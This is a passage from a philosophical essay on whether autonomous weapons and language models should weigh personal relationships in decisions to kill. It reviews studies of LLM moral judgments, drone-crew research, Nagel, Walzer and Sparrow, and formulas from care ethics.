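Most models agreed with utilitarianism on impartial concern but disagreed with it on harm. Of the 14 that answered consistently on impartial concern, ten scored significantly higher than people. Of the 11 that answered consistently on harm, nine scored significantly lower. The researchers found similar results for the nine models they compared on another 90 statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts on utilitarianism checked.

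But the strong impartial concern came mainly from small models. GPT-4 scored about the same as people did, while Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. The questionnaire also measures generosity, since three of the five statements on impartial concern are about giving up a leg, a kidney or money one doesn't need. Gilligan's interviewee Claire, who counted strangers among the people we are connected to, might have agreed with some of those. Of the five, care theorists would most clearly reject the statement that people "should not favor the well-being of people who are especially close to them", in the wording reprinted in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026). A model's average over all five statements can't show how strongly it agreed with that one.

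Other tests use the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save five, as in the runaway mine train case. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering gave more utilitarian answers to both versions than a model without that training. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and varied the wording.

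The wording of the prompt strongly affected the answers. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", but every time when the prompt described the situation. Nine days before the 14% result, it had answered yes to the same question 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed something in the software around the model, such as a safety filter. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered yes, whereas the reasoning model o3-mini answered yes 2% of the time with the original wording and 71% with a full description.

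Himmelreich concludes that no single prompt can reveal a model's moral views. He also sees signs of a "utilitarian default", since all four models recommended pulling the lever at least 94% of the time once the prompt described the case. That label seems too strong, since many people who reject utilitarianism would also pull the lever, for example because they accept a death they foresee but do not intend. The footbridge case is the better test because it has the same numbers but requires using a man's body to stop the trolley. When the prompt described that case as fully, the two models without reasoning training refused every time, and the other two were divided.

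### Models that deliberate together

An army might want several models to check one another before relying on their advice. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, give a reason for caution. They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rate how acceptable harmful acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model first answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas with one or two copies of itself for up to six rounds.

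Discussion made the models more willing to approve of directly harming one person for the sake of others. Across the six models, it raised the odds of a higher rating in such cases by a factor of about 1.8. All six shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. When the harm was indirect, as with pulling a lever, the ratings did not change significantly. Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such cases.

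The reason the models changed is less clear. On the Oxford scale, discussion made five of the six more accepting of harm to innocent people. The paper reports that impartial concern also rose overall, but its figures for individual models are mostly negative, which appears to mean that it fell. The evidence that the models became more tolerant of harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they became more concerned for everyone. Utilitarianism requires both, and a model that became only more tolerant of harm could approve of harm that no utilitarian would accept.

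### Strangers, friends and family

Two studies from 2026 come closer to Gilligan's concerns because they change who is involved and keep the rest of the case the same. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

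Without these changes, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Each change made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, making the benefits explicit had the largest effect on the models, and turning a stranger into a relative had the smallest. The opposite was true of the 132 people in a small survey, who moved by 12.2 points for someone close and 8.3 points for explicit benefits. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded most to suffering and closeness. Most of these models are therefore more sensitive to results, relative to relationships, than people are, but they start from rules and respond to both. Someone who fears a robot that kills for its own side might also be glad that closeness affects the models less.

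*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. Six models were given scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The 1,296 prompts asked whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether "you" report it. The models nearly always answered that reporting was right but predicted that people would often stay silent to protect someone close. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but predicted that loyalty would keep people from doing so. The models' own decisions were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

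The models could evidently describe how loyalty affects people, but that doesn't show they were wrong to give it little weight. Their preference for reporting doesn't make them utilitarian either, since a simple rule about reporting crimes would produce the same preference. Oddly, the criminal in the prompts is the witness's friend or relative, but the last question asks whether the model reports the crime. A human with no tie to the criminal might well answer as impartially as the models did.

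*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models rely on different moral values than a representative sample of people does, and that the differences grow as models become more capable, which is a reason not to assume that the gap will close by itself. The newest models named in these tests, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and their successors may answer differently. None of the studies put a model in charge of a weapon, and a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to how it would use one.

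### Impartial but not utilitarian

The narrow form of the objection holds against Jeremy, the governor's search for the least carnage, and any program whose reward is simply a count of casualties. It fails as a criticism of machine ethics in general, because the surveys contain at least as many rule-based systems as utilitarian ones, and because most language models in the Greatest Good Benchmark gave answers that rejected harming innocent people for a greater good. Maximising a score doesn't make a program utilitarian, since the score can also include the medic's loyalty to a comrade.

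The wide form of the objection is stronger. It covers the governor's prohibitions as well as Jeremy's sum, and the models that would report a best friend for burglary seem to be following an impartial rule. But rules need not be impartial, since a military robot could have duties like W.D.'s to keep promises and return favours.

Critics would therefore do better to call these machines impartial than utilitarian, since more of them are impartial. But impartiality is harder to condemn, as the case of the family at the checkpoint shows.

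## Whether relationships should count in decisions to kill

Suppose a machine does ignore how people are related to one another. In most of life this would be a fault. A father who gave his daughter no more attention than any other child, for example, would be a bad father. Ignoring relationships is less clearly a fault in a soldier, or in a machine doing a soldier's work, because war gives people strong reasons to favour some lives over others.

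### The case for ignoring them

The law of war protects civilians whoever they are. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) bases this protection on rights. Everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. Soldiers lose it because they bear arms and are dangerous to others, but civilians keep it even if their state started the war unjustly. The right therefore does not depend on personal relationships. A soldier may know that a woman in an enemy village has a son who is a fighter and that she cheered when the soldier's comrade died, but she has the same right not to be attacked as the soldier's own mother.

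Loyalty can threaten this protection. In the Army's survey in Iraq, violations were more common among troops who had lost a comrade, and many respondents would have allowed torture to save one. In both cases a bond with one person becomes a reason to hurt another, and a machine without comrades would not have that reason.

Counting the relationships of the people under attack can be unfair, even though it seems kinder. Suppose a patrol can get past an enemy post by killing either of two sentries, a father of five or a single man. If a program adds 0.2 deaths for every dependant, killing the father counts as two deaths and killing the single man as one, so the program selects the single man. That may be tolerable between soldiers, who are both legitimate targets. Among civilians, the same rule would count an old man with no living relatives half as much as a mother of five, and would favour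 bombing his side of the street over hers.

### What care asks of a soldier

Care theorists can reply that care, which Claire extended to strangers, is not the same as favouring one's own people. Terry builds an ethics of war on relationality, experience, empathy and responsibility, and includes the relationships between fighters and civilians and between drone operators and their targets among those that matter. On this view, the soldier at a checkpoint already has a relationship with the foreign family in the car, because he has stopped them and could kill them. He doesn't have to like them, but he has to notice their situation, for instance when a driver keeps moving because he did not understand the signal.

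This is a good answer to the charge that a soldier's care must be limited to his own platoon. It also explains what care can add to a rule against shooting civilians, since the soldier must understand the driver's behaviour to apply the rule correctly. But a soldier who pays attention to everyone must still choose when the family's safety conflicts with his friend's, and attention alone does not stop him from choosing his friend. Care theorists also disagree about how far care extends. Noddings, for example, has doubts about whether it extends to distant people.

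Care therefore seems safer as an addition to impartial rules than as a replacement for them. Let $L$ be the set of attacks that the law permits and $R$ the set of attacks that someone has a sufficient relational reason not to make. The acceptable attacks would then be

$$P=L\setminus R.$$

A relationship could justify sparing someone, but not an otherwise forbidden attack. A soldier could spare a fighter because the fighter has children, but could not kill a civilian to avenge a friend. Even so, the spared fighter may later kill someone in the next patrol who also has children. And if fighters learned that the enemy spared men with families beside them, some would presumably keep their families nearby.

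### Operators who watch before they kill

The crew of an armed drone often face reasons of this kind because they may watch a man for weeks. Clark and Enemark argue that an ethics of care should guide operators' decisions, because traditional just war thinking can obscure injustices such as knowingly depriving a family of the person who looks after it. Infantrymen also kill fathers, usually without knowing it, but a drone operator who has seen a man's children cannot claim that their loss was unforeseeable.

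If the duty depends on knowledge, however, an air force could escape it by avoiding the knowledge. Phelps, a military insider who writes about drone crews, has proposed something close to this, according to The Intercept (2021). He suggests making remote killing psychologically easier through more social distance between operators and targets, technical language for the people involved, and a division of labour. The person who studies a man's daily life would not be the one who fires or who sees his family grieve. This might well protect operators, but the man's children would still lose their father, and the person who fired would know less about what the strike had done. An autonomous weapon could extend this division so that nobody had to see the family.

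The Intercept also quotes an account of a strike that caused no collateral damage. Its writer had watched the family mourn in high definition and thought the son would become a terrorist because of the strike. So even a commander who cares only about winning has some reason to count a broken relationship against a strike.

### What research on drone crews has found

It is natural to assume that crews who watch a family for longer find the killing harder. Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown drones himself, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators who had killed people with Predator and Reaper drones. They came from 13 squadrons across the United States. His results were mixed:

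| Circumstance | Effect on the crew's psychological response to killing |
|---|---|
| Friendly ground troops were in danger | Among the highest rates of response |
| The strike caused or nearly caused collateral damage | Among the highest rates of response |
| The crew tracked the target for a long time beforehand | No appreciable difference |
| The video was in high definition | No effect found |

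More than a fifth of those interviewed reported both positive and negative emotions about the same event. About 4%, which would be four or five people, had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them had tried to hide this from their superiors. Crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely as others to report a negative emotional response to their first strike.

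The result about tracking conflicts with a common explanation of operators' distress. Huntington and Eckert (2022), in *‘We watched his whole life unfold. . .Then you watch the death’*, argue that watching people closely for a long time offsets the emotional protection of distance. They quote an operator whose crew watched a man play with his children, sometimes for months, before killing him. They also point out that drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, although drone operators are in no danger of being shot down.

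Both findings could be right. Campo compared drone crews with one another, and perhaps they all see enough of their targets that an extra month makes little difference. The gap between a drone crew and a bomber crew that sees only a building could be much larger. But equal rates of PTSD do not show that watching is the cause. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes research that links operators' moral distress and fatigue to the pace of operations and shift work as well as to constant exposure to images.

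The rate of PTSD among drone operators is uncertain. PBS's *As Drone Use Surges, Pilots Report High Stress Levels* puts 4% of operators at high risk of PTSD, compared with 12–14% of troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan who have it. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, finds that operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, and sometimes more often. It cites a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within two years. These figures are hard to compare because being at high risk of PTSD is not the same as having it.

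Some operators describe intimacy without much distress. Common Dreams (2012) reports that a dozen pilots, sensor operators and analysts at three American bases told the New York Times they felt a certain closeness to Afghan family life, but none acknowledged feelings for Afghans that would keep them awake at night. People interviewed on a military base may want to sound composed, but public accounts by former operators are also biased. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, who analysed memoirs, interviews and documentaries, note that their material reflects American and British perspectives. Operators who were content with the work may also be less likely to appear in documentaries about it.

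The crews form bonds with the people they may kill, but according to *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, they also grow familiar with the troops they protect, who often don't know that the crew is there. Danger to those troops produced some of the highest rates of response in Campo's interviews, while extra time watching the target made no appreciable difference. This supports the worry about partiality, because the cameras can strengthen loyalty to one's own side as well as create sympathy for a target.

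Whether sympathy improves decisions is a further question. *The Distance Paradox*, an article on Reaper crews in a Royal Air Force journal, describes how close observation can "re-humanise" targets, and presents empathy with them as having drawbacks as well as benefits. An operator may be distressed by a strike that was right and untroubled by one that was wrong. To test Clark and Enemark's proposal, researchers would have to find out whether crews who knew about a target's dependants made different decisions, and whether those were better. Campo's figure for people who opted out of strikes is the closest evidence, but people can opt out for many reasons.

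### Hostility as a personal relation

Relationships can matter in decisions to kill without any appeal to care. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *War and Massacre* (1972) that enemies have a relationship with each other that limits what they may do. He was writing during the Vietnam War against the view that a good enough result can justify any means.

Nagel argues that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may dispute the fare, but you shouldn't mock his accent or flatten his tyre, because the quarrel isn't about those things. In war, you may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at you, because you are responding to the threat he poses. But you may not shoot his wife and children nearby to distract him and capture him. Nagel considers the atomic bombing of Hiroshima the same act on a larger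 scale, because it pressured the Japanese government by killing people who threatened nobody.

The principle also limits how soldiers may attack a legitimate target. Medics are protected because they attend to needs that a wounded man has as a human being, and the enemy has no quarrel with him in that respect. Nagel condemned napalm and flamethrowers for a similar reason, arguing that they attack a soldier as a human being too, since they burn and disfigure him far beyond what is needed to stop him from fighting.

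Nagel suggests, tentatively, that an attacker should be able to justify an act to its victim. A soldier can say to the enemy he bayonets, "It's either you or me." But an attacker could hardly tell the people of Hiroshima that he had to burn them to give their government an incentive to surrender. A utilitarian would offer them that justification if he thought the benefits large enough. Nagel replies that this justification is addressed to the world at large, but that treating someone terribly puts you in a special relation to that person, which you may have to defend to him in particular.

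The rule of distinction already depends on a relationship between attacker and target, since soldiers may properly be hostile to anybody who throws grenades at them. The rule differs from an ethics of care because the soldiers need not know whether the grenade thrower has a family. It is also impartial in one sense, because it applies to anybody who throws grenades at them. The wide form of the objection, which faults every impartial system for leaving out relationships, therefore goes too far. A machine that applied the rule correctly would take account of the relationship between attacker and target, at least in its effects.

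Nagel's principle might protect the soldiers at the funeral better than the governor's rule about landmarks does. He uses "innocent" to mean currently harmless, and men burying a friend are not attacking anyone. But he describes the threat from an army as armed people pursuing military objectives, which could include soldiers between battles. Nagel admits that his principle doesn't always give a clear answer, and this is probably one of the unclear cases.

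### Respect for the enemy

Robert Sparrow applied Nagel's account to autonomous weapons in 2016. He argued that if the weapon chooses the target, then in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, so the relationship between attacker and target is missing. But he recognised that this treats the robot as the killer. A robot that isn't a moral agent may be only a tool, and then the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people she intends to kill. She may not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

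Sparrow therefore turned to what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared custom. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong hostility to robots allowed to kill, and concluded that using them would be disrespectful however accurately they chose their targets. He conceded that relying on custom made the case weaker than critics might prefer, but still thought it strong enough to justify a treaty against such weapons.

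Customs change, and if people get used to autonomous weapons, the argument loses its force, even though nothing has changed for the people the weapons kill. Public attitudes may also depend on which question people are asked. In Malle and colleagues' drone study, most participants who were willing to judge a machine said it should fire. But they were not asked whether a machine should be making the decision, so their answers don't refute Sparrow.

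Sparrow also made an argument that doesn't depend on custom. Responding to Arkin's comparison of robots with human soldiers, he objected that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that others typically kill three. In Nagel's terms, one couldn't justify the killing to either of the two civilians by citing a lower average. This is a strong objection to carelessness, but it also applies to careless soldiers, and it doesn't settle whether a commander should send robots or soldiers if some mistakes are unavoidable either way.

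### Soldiers who hold their fire

Walzer discusses five stories of soldiers who came upon an enemy who posed no immediate threat. In the First World War, the poet Wilfred Owen's unit saw a lone German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out, as if about to dive into the ground. He looked so funny that nobody offered to shoot him. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell spared a man running along a trench while holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but that this man was visibly a "fellow-creature".

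The most reflective account comes from Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant who had an Austrian officer in his sights. The Austrian lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He thought the war was justified and knew it was his duty to fire, but he felt that killing a man alone like that would be murder. He asked his corporal whether he would shoot, and the corporal also refused.

None of these men had any previous bond with the person they spared. Walzer holds that shooting would have been permissible in all five cases, because soldiers as a class have become dangerous to others and so remain open to attack even while they wash or smoke. Those who hold their fire do less than they are permitted, and he calls this kindness. Walzer's book is the most prominent statement of the traditional view of war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics of this view deny that the law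 of armed conflict is morally justified in itself. Most of them would leave the law roughly as it is, but think that a person should follow conscience where the two conflict.

A soldier's kindness may endanger other people. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare away a German who had wandered across their line of fire at sunrise. A sergeant objected that the German would now tell his friends where Trevelyan's trenches were. Kindness may also save nobody. Robert Graves disliked the idea of shooting a German in his bath, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed the man. Similarly, a drone operator who opts out of a strike may not save anyone if a colleague takes over.

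Armies have sometimes tried to turn this reluctance to shoot into a rule. The code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War said that soldiers should not fire on sentries and outposts except to drive them back to their lines. Walzer explains that such limits have never been stable, because they favour the larger and better equipped army and the weaker side refuses to keep them. An engineer could write Lieber's rule into a robot, but Orwell was not following a rule when he chose not to shoot the soldier who was holding up his trousers.

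Huntington and Eckert connect these stories with drones. They argue that the unsuspecting soldier deserves respect because both sides are vulnerable. A drone crew is physically safe, but its work requires it to find vulnerable targets, so many of the people it kills are in much the same position as the man in the bath.

### Killing without anger

Arkin wants to prevent the crimes of frightened and angry soldiers. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more concerned about systematic killing carried out coldly. They accept that rage and hatred cause atrocities and that fixed rules are valuable because soldiers' judgement is unreliable. But they argue that some of the worst violence in modern history was systematic, and that autonomous weapons repeat some of its features.

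Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described in 1973 how authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation weaken ordinary moral inhibitions. Authorisation allows people to leave responsibility to a higher authority, and Renic and Schwarz think a computer can take that role if its operators believe it knows better than they do. Routinisation divides the killing into procedural tasks, so people concentrate on doing each task well and have fewer occasions to ask what it is for. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. It can also affect the killers, who stop making their own judgements.

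Vietnam is Renic and Schwarz's most useful example because it was a war and not a programme of extermination. Robert McNamara, a car executive who became US defense secretary, tried to manage the war through numbers, and success came to mean a high body count. This gave troops a reason to classify people as enemies on very little evidence, such as a conical hat and loose clothing. Renic and Schwarz find a similar danger in the American drone programme. An intelligence source said that analysts thought of a target as a "selector" and eventually stopped using his name.

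The claim that the drone programme dehumanised its targets seems to conflict with the accounts of operators who came to know a family. Renic and Schwarz explain in a note that the dehumanisation occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe the strikes as intimate and stressful for crews. If so, replacing the crew with a machine would remove people who often saw the target as a person, while leaving in place the officials who saw him as an entry in a database.

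Renic and Schwarz's evidence for their prediction is still indirect. People did the killing in their historical cases, and they deny that autonomous weapons are morally close to genocide. A robot with Arkin's prohibitions might have refused to kill many of the villagers who ended up in the body count, but only if it recognised them as civilians and its commanders gave it an honest definition of the enemy. In Vietnam, the pressure to produce high numbers worked against such a definition.

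### Artillery, mines and missiles

Soldiers were killing people they never met long before anyone built a robot. If an argument condemns autonomous weapons only because there is no personal encounter, it also condemns most artillery. Applied to three familiar weapons, the arguments give different results:

| What the argument asks for | Artillery fired at an enemy battery | Mine on a footpath | Missile fired at a distant headquarters |
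|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to those who depend on the target | The gunners see nobody | Nobody is watching when it explodes | Planners may be able to find out who lives there |
| Hostility directed at its proper object | Yes, if the battery is a threat | No, if farmers also use the path | Yes, unless the aim is to terrorise the city around it |
| Means that custom does not regard as disrespectful | Mostly accepted | Many people feel uneasy | Mostly accepted, with some unease |
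| A chance to show mercy | Very little | None | Very little after launch |
| People who remain aware of what they are doing | Difficult when firing is routine | Difficult once they have left | Difficult when many people share the task |

Nagel's principle distinguishes these weapons most clearly. It permits gunners to shell a battery that is firing at them, even if they never see its crew, but rules out a mine that will kill whoever comes along. An autonomous weapon can satisfy the principle if it attacks a radar that is guiding missiles. It violates the principle if it kills a noncombatant because his movements resemble those of known fighters, since nothing about him justifies the attack. Sparrow's argument from custom can also distinguish a robot from a howitzer, but it can't explain why people ought to find the robot more disrespectful.

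Clark and Enemark's concern about knowingly causing harm applies less directly to gunners, who have no video of the families near their target. But it would be odd to conclude that artillery is morally safer because its users know less. A more sensible version of the concern would require people to find out what they reasonably can. That is very little for gunners under fire but a great deal for an army that has kept a camera over a house for a week. If an autonomous weapon collected the same images, its commanders could not excuse themselves by saying that nobody had looked.

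The comparison is less damaging to Renic and Schwarz's argument, because they already accept that systematic killing is older than autonomous weapons and comes in degrees. Their argument depends on whether the new weapons make systematic killing faster and easier. An autonomous weapon that fired one carefully chosen shot a month would worry them less than an artillery campaign with a daily quota.

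How much a machine reduces the chance for the kind of mercy Walzer describes depends largely on what it replaces. A barrage kills the man in his bath along with everyone else in the trench, so a loitering munition used instead removes almost no opportunity to spare him, and it may kill fewer people. A machine that replaces a sniper removes someone who might have decided not to shoot.

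## Whether a machine can take relationships into account

A sniper who decides not to shoot is responding to something about the man in his sights. A machine could respond to the same thing only if someone had described it in a form that a program can use. Relationships are easier to describe in this way than one might expect. The harder questions are what the machine should do with the description and whether acting on it would be anything like care.

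### Adding up ties

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a formula for the ethics of care. They describe a situation as a network, in which two people have a tie if what happens to one can directly affect the other. They choose one person as the centre and keep only the people within a few ties of her. The score of an action is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\psi_{uv}\bigl(s_u(t),s_v(t)\bigr).$$

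The time step $t$ runs from 0, when the action occurs, to $H$, the last step in the calculation. The state $s_u(t)$ describes how person $u$ is doing at step $t$, for instance whether he is alive. $E$ is the set of ties in the network, and $\psi_{uv}$ is the value of the tie between $u$ and $v$ given their states at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The sum includes only the values of ties, with no separate term for any individual.

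In an invented example, a commander can hit an enemy post from the east or the west. Seven civilians live nearby: a mother and her two children, a man who looks after his blind father, and two truck drivers who are friends. They have five ties, including the one between the children. The commander is the centre of the network, but his own ties are left out. A tie is worth 1 at each step if both people are alive and 0 if either is dead. With $\gamma=0.9$ and three steps, a tie that survives is worth $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$. The eastern strike would kill the drivers, and the western strike would kill the mother and the man.

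| | Civilians killed | Ties left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike from the east | 2 | 4 | 4 × 2.71 = 10.84 |
| Strike from the west | 2 | 2 | 2 × 2.71 = 5.42 |

Counting deaths doesn't distinguish between the two strikes, but summing the value of ties makes the eastern one preferable. This sum also improves on a fixed penalty for every dependant because it includes later changes in ties. For example, if a neighbour takes in the orphans at the second step, her ties to them can gain value.

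A full utilitarian calculation could also distinguish between the strikes, since the orphans' lives would go worse. The two approaches differ only if a relationship matters beyond its effect on anyone's well-being. Suppose the blind father has dementia, never learns that his son is dead and gets equally good care from a nurse. A utilitarian would count no loss to the father, even though his relationship with his son has ended.

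### People with few ties

The formula counts each driver for one tie and the mother for two, with the ugly consequence that a hermit with no ties counts for nothing. The program would kill a hundred hermits to spare one driver.

The program also treats families strangely. If everyone in a household of four has a tie to everyone else, killing all four breaks six ties. Killing one member of each of four such households breaks twelve, three for each person killed. The program therefore ranks killing the whole household as the better outcome. Few care theorists would want to defend that ranking, though one can see a reason for it, since nobody in the household would survive to mourn.

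The obvious repair is to put the individual people back in:

$$U(s)=\sum_{v}\psi_v(s_v)+\sum_{(u,v)}\psi_{uv}(s_u,s_v).$$

Kanwal and colleagues use this fuller sum both as their standard of moral value and as their version of utilitarianism, although the usual utilitarian formula has no second part. If every living person is worth 10 and every tie 1, the hermit counts for 10, each driver for 11 and the mother for 12. Killing a hundred hermits is then far worse than killing one driver. But the hermit still counts for less than the mother, and the choice of 10 is arbitrary. An engineer could instead make the machine consider ties only when two strikes would kill equally many people. Then no number of ties could outweigh a life, though the hermit would still be killed rather than any one person with ties.

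It would be unfair to blame Kanwal and colleagues for all this, since they describe their versions of the ethical theories as caricatures and do not test the care formula on any case. The formula is still useful because it shows exactly what results from adding only relationships.

The formula answers the complaint that relationships never reach the program, provided somebody can supply a list of them. Such a list would also help an army that wanted to put pressure on a man through his family. The formula does not answer the complaint that a bond loses its meaning when an engineer turns it into a weight, because $\psi$ is a weight. It also does not easily handle Held's example of the son who honours his father because of their years together. It uses the states of the two people at each step, so their history counts only if someone has stored it in those states.

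Many care theorists would also reject the role *Bounded Morality* gives to care. In the paper, care is a way to reason with less computation when a few people depend closely on one another and computing power is limited. But Gilligan thought that care changes what we see as a moral problem.

### Where the network ends

Which relationships the machine considers depends on whom the engineer puts at the centre of the network and how far the network extends. If a soldier is at the centre and the network stops at his friends, it includes his platoon but not the village he is shelling. That would build in the partiality that critics of care fear. The definition of a tie gives some protection against this, because on a natural reading a soldier who stops a car at a checkpoint has a tie to everyone in it. By the same reasoning, a bomber crew has a tie to everyone within range of its bombs, which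 makes the network much larger.

Large networks take a lot of computing power to analyze. Seven people can have at most 21 ties among them, while 1,000 people can have 499,500. Kanwal and colleagues point out that a program with fixed computing power must therefore look fewer steps ahead as the network grows. In the simplest version of their model of computing requirements, doubling the number of people and ties roughly halves the number of steps.

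In their only worked example, an online platform tries to reduce polarisation among five people: two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two sides. Sanctions make a user less polarised immediately but also cause resentment, which spreads. Each option gets a score, and scores closer to zero are better. A program that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this scores −0.088, while sanctioning the extremists alone scores −0.297. A program that looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists. By then, resentment would have spread through all the connector's contacts, so sanctioning him too scores −0.715, compared with −0.581 for the extremists alone. These figures come from assumed values, not data about real users, but a commander who bombs a funeral could make the same mistake as the two-step program if he counts the fighters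 killed that day and ignores what their relatives do the next year.

The example also shows how crude categories limit a program. If the program puts the connector in the same category as the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, and looking further ahead no longer helps. Similarly, a weapon that classifies both an enemy commander and a frightened conscript only as "combatants" cannot take the difference between them into account.

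### Duties that come with a role

An engineer can avoid weights by attaching duties to roles. For example, a captor must protect his prisoners. With $O$ for "it is obligatory that", the rule is

$$\text{$x$ holds $y$ prisoner}\;\Rightarrow\;O(\text{$x$ protects $y$}).$$

This rule refers to a relationship but is still impartial, because every captor has the same duty to every prisoner. It therefore avoids the problem of the hermit, since a prisoner with no friends has as strong a claim as one with five children. The law of war already contains duties of this kind, and engineers could collect others by asking marines and medics what they expect of one another.

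Arkin's laboratory has built a civilian system that works along these lines. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers misread their blank expressions and the relationship suffers. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describe a robot that sits in on therapy sessions and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk. Its design comes from the ethical governor for armed robots, as Arkin notes in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*. The old governor could only permit or block an attack, whereas the new one has to choose a suitable response. It uses six rules, which the team based on clinical manuals:

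| Rule | What makes the robot step in |
|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its average volume for too long |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer and says more than "uh-huh" |
| No withdrawing | The patient is silent for too long |
| Stay until the end | The patient's seat is empty for too long |
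| Keep everyone safe | The patient or the carer is in a situation that the program lists as risky |

Five of the six rules monitor only the patient. A carer who talks down to the patient breaks none of them, but if the patient walks out because of it, his leaving triggers the robot. This is odd for a system meant to protect the dignity of both people. The rule about silence is better because it treats withdrawal as a sign that the patient needs help, and the robot then tries to draw him back into the conversation.

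A second component of the robot comes closer to representing the relationship itself. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, a page about the project, this component estimates the patient's shame and the carer's empathy, and the robot responds with nonverbal cues if the empathy falls short. The gap between shame and empathy depends on both people, so it can't be identified by describing only one of them.

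The team tested the governor by running it on a humanoid robot in simulated situations, showing videos of these to people aged 60 or over and asking them whether the robot had responded appropriately. This is a sensible way to find out whether older people would accept such a robot, but the team would have to study patients and carers who live with one to learn whether it improves relationships.

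Role norms are hard to apply when roles conflict. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, imagines a robot that gets contradictory orders from two people. He asks whether it should obey its owner, the more powerful of the two, the one it likes better or the one with the more ethical request. The robot with the medicine has this problem if the hospital tells it to hurry and the wounded marine tells it to stay. Asaro points out that a robot's designers have to choose how it resolves such conflicts, whereas people choose for themselves.

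Role norms also don't help where nobody has a suitable role. The men at the funeral are mourners to one another, but their only role in relation to the drone's commander is that of enemy. Role norms supply some of the missing facts and avoid the complaint about weights, but they cover only relationships that a community has already named and attached duties to.

### Care in the design process

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, wants designers to build robots around care without requiring the robots to reason about it. Her method, care-centred value sensitive design, starts from care practices, her term for the attitudes, actions and interactions through which people in a particular setting look after someone. As *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* explains, she builds on Tronto, who divided care into four stages, each with its own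 value. Caring about someone requires attentiveness to a need, caring for them requires taking responsibility for it, giving care requires competence, and receiving care involves responsiveness.

Designers who use the method examine the setting, the practice, the people involved and the type of robot, and ask how the robot would affect each value. Understanding the practice helps them decide what the robot should be able to do. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* describes the aim as a robot whose use gives rise to care values.

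For the medicine robot, designers would watch medics at work before writing any code. They might notice that a good medic keeps talking to a casualty, partly to calm him and partly because his answers show whether he is losing consciousness. They could give the robot a radio link so that a medic can talk to the marine while the machine applies traction. This would give the marine human company, even though the robot has no understanding of comradeship.

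This approach can supply facts that a programmer at a desk would miss, and it doesn't turn a relationship into a numerical weight. It also avoids much of the argument about participation, because people still do the caring. But there is little evidence about how well it works. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024), an article on designing robots for good care, says its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed the method.

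The method also fits weapons badly, because a care practice aims at the well-being of the person who receives the care, and nobody fires a missile for the good of its target. Designers could use the method to protect bystanders or to make sure someone collects the wounded after an attack. But the most they could do to care for the target might be to refuse to build the weapon.

Asaro would probably welcome the shift away from the robot's own reasoning. He thinks we should judge robots together with the people and institutions around them, and that engineers should work on real moral problems in limited tasks instead of trying to build a general moral reasoner. He warns that a robot programmed with an existing policy enforces the morality of that policy. For example, if a hospital's rules lead to the neglect of patients without visitors, its robot will neglect them too.

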